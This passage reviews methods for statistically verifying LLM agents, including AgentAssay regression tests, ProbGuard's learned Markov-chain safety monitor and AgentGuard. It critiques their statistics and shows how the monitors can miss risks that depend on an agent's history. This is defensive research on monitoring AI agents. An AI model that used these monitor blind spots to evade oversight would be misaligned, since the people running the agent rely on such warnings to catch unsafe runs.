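Researchers checked other neural networks by sampling their runs before they checked language models this way. Gros and colleagues introduced deep statistical model checking in 2020 and applied it to a network trained to steer a simulated car around a racetrack on which the controls sometimes fail. The network always makes the same choice in the same state, so the network and the track together form a Markov chain, from which an analyst can sample runs and count crashes. PyDSMC, a tool from 2025, applies the same method to agents in Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for simulated environments.

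Those runs take little time or money, and the simulator can restart them exactly. A run of an LLM agent may take minutes or cost several dollars, so the number of runs matters much more for these agents.

### Regression tests with AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents software for testing whether a change to an agent's instructions made the agent worse. It reports 7,605 test runs, which cost 227 dollars in total. The agents used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code.

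The software's verdict is "pass" if the confidence interval for p lies above θ, "fail" if it lies below θ and "inconclusive" if it contains θ. The paper's proof relies on the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the software mainly uses the Wilson interval, which is not sound. This can change a verdict, as in one of the paper's examples, where 180 of 200 runs pass and θ is 0.85. The agent passes because the Wilson interval starts at 0.8506, but the verdict would be "inconclusive" with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which starts at 0.8498.

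Bhardwaj defines a scenario as having a single input, so p describes repeated runs on that one task only.

Bhardwaj's main claim is that Wald's sequential test saves 78 per cent of the runs, stopping after an average of 22 instead of a fixed 100. However, every run in this comparison passed. If an agent never fails, the sequential test always stops at the same point, which depends only on the test's settings. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, a test of a 0.90 pass rate against 0.80 accepts 0.90 after 20 passes in a row, whichever model the agent uses. This explains why the reported average has a standard deviation of zero. For an agent whose pass rate is exactly 0.90, Bhardwaj estimates that the test would take about 52 runs, so the saving would be much smaller.

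The shorter test also gives less information about the agent. After 22 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on f is 12.7 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent after 100 such runs.

The reported run counts and costs are hard to reconcile. Bhardwaj repeated each check 25 times for ten combinations of model and scenario. The fixed-length checks alone would take 25,000 runs, more than three times the 7,605 reported for the whole project. Perhaps the repetitions shared runs and so were not independent. If the total instead leaves out some runs, that could also explain the costs. Spending 227 dollars on 7,605 runs works out to 3 cents per run, but the paper lists average costs of less than half a cent.

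AgentAssay can also test statistically for differences between old and new "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise each trace in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. The paper reports that this test had a power of 86 per cent, while tests of the pass rate had a power of zero. But the pass rate never changed, so those tests had nothing to detect. The paper also gives the power of the fingerprint test as 79 per cent in another place. Bhardwaj had not yet run the planned experiments with deliberately damaged agents, so it is unclear how many of the detected differences were real changes rather than false alarms. Even a real change in behaviour, such as longer answers, may be harmless.

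### What recorded traces can be used for

The paper's largest claimed saving is 100 per cent, from using recorded traces instead of new runs. This works for some questions. Suppose the shop has 1,000 traces of its current refund agent and adds a rule that the agent must never promise a payment date. It can check the old traces against the rule without new runs. If the traces come from independent runs on randomly drawn tasks, the number that follow the rule gives an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval for how often the agent follows it.

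The traces must contain whatever the rule refers to, here the full text of the messages. If the shop thought of the rule because it noticed a violation in those traces, it needs fresh runs to estimate how often violations happen, since the old traces are certain to include at least one.

Old traces can't show how a changed agent behaves. Bhardwaj acknowledges that comparing two versions requires new runs of the new one. The old version's traces can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs. But the paper's cost comparison lists a regression check with no new runs, and it leaves out what the recorded runs cost.

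### A simulation with one LLM-driven agent

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, used MultiVeStA, an established statistical model checker, to study what happens when an LLM takes over one decision in a larger simulation. The simulation was Schelling's segregation model, in which members of two groups live on a grid and move to an empty square if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The grid had 400 squares and about 320 inhabitants, all but one of which compared group labels directly. For the remaining one, an LLM read a short message from each neighbour, such as "Sky is beautiful", and decided whether that neighbour loved the same colour, blue or red.

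The researchers first tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on similar messages. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, gave wrong answers or got stuck on some of them. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed all 24 tests, so they used the 4-billion-parameter version in the simulation.

MultiVeStA estimated the average share of satisfied inhabitants after each of 60 steps. Twenty simulations were enough to get 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than 0.1. The simulations took 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours), compared with about 2 seconds for the version without an LLM. Each simulation made 61 calls to the LLM, each taking about 7.3 seconds.

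The two versions showed no statistically significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the LLM judged its neighbours correctly, because its inhabitant made up about 0.3 per cent of the population. Even if the LLM had been wrong every time, the average would have changed by much less than the width of the intervals, unless the inhabitant's moves had unsettled many others.

Twenty simulations were enough because the average hardly varied from one simulation to the next. They would be much less informative about a yes-or-no property of the whole run. If all 20 satisfied such a property, the upper bound on f would still be 13.9 per cent.

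### Finding the best way to recover

When an agent fails partway through a task, the software around it may let it retry, have it verify its work or replace it with another agent. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how reliably testers can tell which of these recovery actions works best. They took 12 saved failures from RecoveryBench, a benchmark for recovery from mistakes, and tried each action eight times on each failure with each of three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), for a total of 864 runs.

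A second batch of runs can pick the same winner as the first even when every action fails, though testers often treat such agreement as a reason to trust the result. With one run per action, two batches for Luna agreed 85.4 per cent of the time, but the chosen action succeeded in only 1.4 per cent of new runs. Whenever the batches agreed, all three actions had tied at zero successes in both.

More runs don't solve the problem if testers record only the winners. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. In each round, the chance that only the first succeeds is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent, and the chance that only the second does is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Two actions with success rates of 20 and 10 per cent have the same chances of winning a round. Xu and colleagues prove that the winners look the same in both cases for any number of runs, so testers must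 report the success rates too.

They also calculated when a tester can certify that one action is the best. With A actions and n runs of each, their rule certifies an action if its observed success rate is ahead of every other by more than

2√(ln(2A/α) / (2n)).

For three actions and α = 0.05, this required lead is 0.27 with 128 runs per action and 0.14 with 512. In simulated data with known success rates, the rule certified the best action in 97.9 per cent of cases at 128 runs when its true lead was 0.40. When the true lead was 0.06, the rule certified the best action in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, even at 512 runs. The required lead falls to 0.06 only at about 2,660 runs per action.

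The rule requires this many runs partly because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative. The approximate formula for comparing two versions of an agent gives about 1,200 runs each for two actions that succeed about half the time and differ by 6 percentage points. It is unrealistic to do either number of runs for every point at which an agent may fail.

Xu and colleagues tested real agent runs, running each action 32 times from 12 saved states. At that sample size, a certificate requires a lead of about 55 percentage points. One result qualified on its own, but none did after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

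They also found that records must show which saved state each run started from. When they shuffled these links in an archive of 48 cases, without changing any action's overall results, 8 to 13 per cent of the conclusions changed. A shop that stores only a list of passes and failures could draw wrong conclusions about its tasks for the same reason.

### The price of a bound

The cost of a run depends on the task. In AgentAssay's experiments, each model averaged between about 100 and 560 tokens per run, and 100 runs cost 29 cents. For a complex agent on a leading model, Bhardwaj estimates 5 to 15 dollars per run. The following table shows what it would cost to reach the zero-failure bounds from an earlier section at these prices, and how long it would take at the speed of Blando and colleagues' simulation.

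| Cost or time per run | f at most 1% (299 clean runs) | f at most 0.1% (2,995 clean runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents | 90 cents | 9 dollars |
| 5 dollars | 1,495 dollars | 14,975 dollars |
| 15 dollars | 4,485 dollars | 44,925 dollars |
| 7.4 minutes | 1.5 days | 15 days |

Running several copies of the agent at once shortens the wait but doesn't lower the price per run. The table also leaves out the work of writing tasks and checking traces. If a person needs five minutes to read each trace, 2,995 traces take about 250 hours.

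None of the three studies combined randomly drawn tasks, a temporal-logic property checked on each trace of an LLM agent, and a sound interval for p. AgentAssay repeated fixed tasks, Blando and colleagues estimated an average, and Xu and colleagues started from selected failures. If an agent costs a few cents per run, the runs for an experiment combining all three features would cost about 100 dollars. Collecting a representative sample of tasks would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

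### Learning a Markov chain from traces

Direct sampling reduces each trace to a pass or fail mark. The alternative is to build a Markov chain from all the steps and compute probabilities from it with an exact model checker. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pro²Guard* to warn of danger during a run. They later renamed the system ProbGuard. One of their examples is a household robot that might heat a metal fork in a microwave.

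1. Abstract the states. The analyst chooses a few yes-or-no facts, here "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". All situations with the same answers become one abstract state, so there are four, plus one for the end of the task.
2. Count the transitions. A program goes through the recorded traces and counts how often each abstract state follows another. Of 184 recorded transitions from the starting state, 31 led to one particular next state, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17 per cent.
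3. Query the chain. The analyst writes the requirement in PCTL, for example P≤0.05(F unsafe), where "unsafe" means that the fork is in the microwave and the microwave is on. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability of reaching that state from the current one.

The computed risk is 4 per cent at the start and 34 per cent once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5 per cent, the system intervenes at the second point, before anyone switches the microwave on. It may stop the robot, ask the user or tell the LLM to reconsider.

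If a transition never occurs in the traces, simple counting gives it a probability of zero, even if it is merely rare. Wang, Sun and colleagues therefore add a small number c to the count of every transition that is physically possible. If C is the number of times the agent went from state i to state j, N is the number of times it left state i, and m is the number of possible next states, the estimate is

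(C + c) / (N + cm).

For rare failures, the result depends mainly on c. Suppose the agent has left a state 100 times without ever moving to a failure, and there are five possible next states. With c = 1, the estimated failure probability is 1/105, or about 1 per cent. With c = 0.1, it is about 0.1 per cent. Both estimates come from the same traces, which only support an upper bound of 3 per cent.

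Wang, Sun and colleagues also use a formula for how much data a chain needs before its answers are probably close to the truth. In their example, the chain has ten states, the permitted error is 0.05 and the confidence level is 99 per cent. One state needs about 1,087 recorded departures, but the analyst has only 400. Every state has to meet a similar requirement, including those the agent seldom enters.

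A learned chain is no better than direct sampling at estimating p. Take the three-state refund chain from the first section, and suppose that 800 of 1,000 recorded runs end in order and 200 end with a broken rule. If the agent spent N steps in the open state, the learned probabilities per step are 800/N and 200/N. The probability of eventually ending in order is then

(800/N) / (800/N + 200/N) = 0.8,

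whatever N is. This is simply the observed pass rate. In larger chains, too, the computed probability of ending in a given final state equals the observed share, as long as the analyst adds no c and every recorded run reaches a final state. The chain is useful for other questions, such as how dangerous the current state is.

### Two histories in one state

The risk estimate relies on the Markov assumption that the abstract state contains everything from the past that affects the future. This assumption fails in the fork example. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a dangerous run in which the user had told the robot to heat the fork in the microwave. The system computed a risk of 4 per cent at the start of that run because the abstract state doesn't include the user's instruction. It would have computed the same risk if the user had told the robot to switch off the television.

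The same problem could arise for the refund agent in an abstract state such as "refund made, customer not yet told". Suppose that in the recorded traces the agent entered this state 1,000 times, and each time it then either told the customer or closed the case without telling them.

| What happened before | Times in this state | Closed in silence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund went through at once | 900 | 9 | 1% |
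| Payment error, then a second attempt | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |

The learned chain assigns a risk of 3.9 per cent to every run in this state. With a limit of 5 per cent, the system never intervenes, even though the agent leaves the customer uninformed in almost a third of the runs with a payment error. The chain gives the correct overall count of 39 silent closures and is wrong only when the shop uses it to judge a particular run.

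More traces would make the figure of 3.9 per cent more precise but would not correct it. The formula for the required amount of data doesn't help either, since it assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain. Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that their data are close to independent because each run starts with a new task and environment. That makes the runs independent of one another, but it doesn't show whether earlier steps within a run still matter once the current abstract state is known.

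An analyst can test the assumption by splitting the visits to a state according to what came before, as in the table. If the shares differ clearly, the state needs another fact, such as "there has been a payment error". Wang, Sun and colleagues did something similar for cars, and one of their facts was whether the car had broken a traffic law in the previous 100 time steps. But each new fact can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recorded visits to each. A short list of facts may also never be enough for an LLM agent, because anything in the conversation so far can affect what it does next.

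### How well the warnings worked

Wang, Sun and colleagues tested their system on simulated household robots and compared it with AgentSpec, an earlier system that applies fixed rules to the agent's actions. In the table, "stop" means that their system halted the robot when the computed risk exceeded the number after the word, and "reflect" means that it prompted the LLM to reconsider instead.

| Safeguard | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
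|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop at 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop at 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Reflect at 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A low limit for stopping made the robot much safer but prevented most of its work. At a limit of 0.5, the new system was worse than AgentSpec on both safety and task completion. Reflection led to fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec but also fewer completed tasks.

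The paper's abstract gives a more favourable impression because its percentages are relative to the unprotected robot. With reflection, the robot completed 47.7 per cent of tasks. The abstract's "80.4% task completion" is that rate divided by the unprotected robot's 59.4 per cent.

For simulated cars, Wang, Sun and colleagues report that the system predicted every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, with the risk limit for a warning set at 0.3. But they had chosen scenarios known to lead to violations, so a system that always gave a warning would also have scored 100 per cent. In one scenario, the computed collision risk was between 0.42 and 0.57 in all three driving situations they list, even with nobody ahead of the car, so a limit of 0.3 would trigger a warning in each. When they raised the limit to 0.7, the system missed the violations in six of the seven scenarios.

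A better test would compare the computed risks with how often runs later become unsafe. If the chain gives a state a risk of 34 per cent, about 34 per cent of the runs in that state should become unsafe when nobody intervenes. The analyst has to make this comparison on traces that were not used to build the chain, and separately for runs with different histories.

### A chain that keeps learning

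*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model continuously while the agent works, so that it can follow changes in behaviour. The model is a Markov decision process, which, unlike a Markov chain, separates the agent's choice of action from its random result. After each update, the model checker Storm recomputes quantities such as the probability of success, and the system can alert a person if any of them crosses a limit.

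The example is RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. Its states are phases of the work, such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug", and its actions are its 14 tools. A developer has to define the states by hand. The paper presents a proof of concept and doesn't measure how accurate the computed probabilities are.

One of Koohestani's queries uses the maximum probability of success to predict how likely a fix is, which can give too high a figure. In a decision process, the maximum is the probability for an agent that makes the best choice in every state. Suppose RepairAgent searches the code 75 per cent of the time, which leads to a fix in 20 per cent of cases, and otherwise looks for similar function calls, which leads to a fix in 60 per cent. Its actual success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, but the maximum is 60 per cent. To predict what the agent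 will do, the analyst has to include how often it chooses each action, which turns the decision process back into a Markov chain. The maximum makes more sense for the probability of failure, where it gives the worst case over all the agent's possible choices.

### Exact answers in a known environment

If the environment's probabilities are known, the analyst doesn't have to learn them from traces. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let an LLM choose the actions in small simulated worlds and computed the exact probability of a safe outcome. In one world, Frozen Lake, a player has to cross a slippery grid of 16 squares without falling into any of four holes. The player moves in the chosen direction only about a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

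The tool starts from the first square, describes it to the LLM in words and asks for a direction. It then adds every square that the player could reach with that move and repeats the question for each new square. Once it has covered all reachable squares, the result is an ordinary Markov chain, which Storm solves. The grid has 11 squares besides the goal and the holes, so the tool needs to ask the LLM at most 11 questions to get the exact probability. Direct sampling would need 9,701 runs in the worst case to estimate the same probability to within 0.01.

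This depends on two restrictions. The LLM is given only the current square, not earlier moves, so the Markov assumption holds by design. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so the LLM always gives the same answer to the same question. The computed probability is exact for that seed, but a different seed might produce different moves and a different probability. To include the LLM's own randomness, the tool would need the probability of each answer, which Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide. Repeating each question many times would estimate these probabilities but reintroduce sampling error.

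The open models in these experiments generally did worse than neural networks trained specifically for the tasks. The method can show this without statistical uncertainty, but it requires a complete description of the environment. To use it on the refund agent, the shop would need to know the probability of every possible customer reply, and the agent would have to choose each action without access to the earlier conversation.
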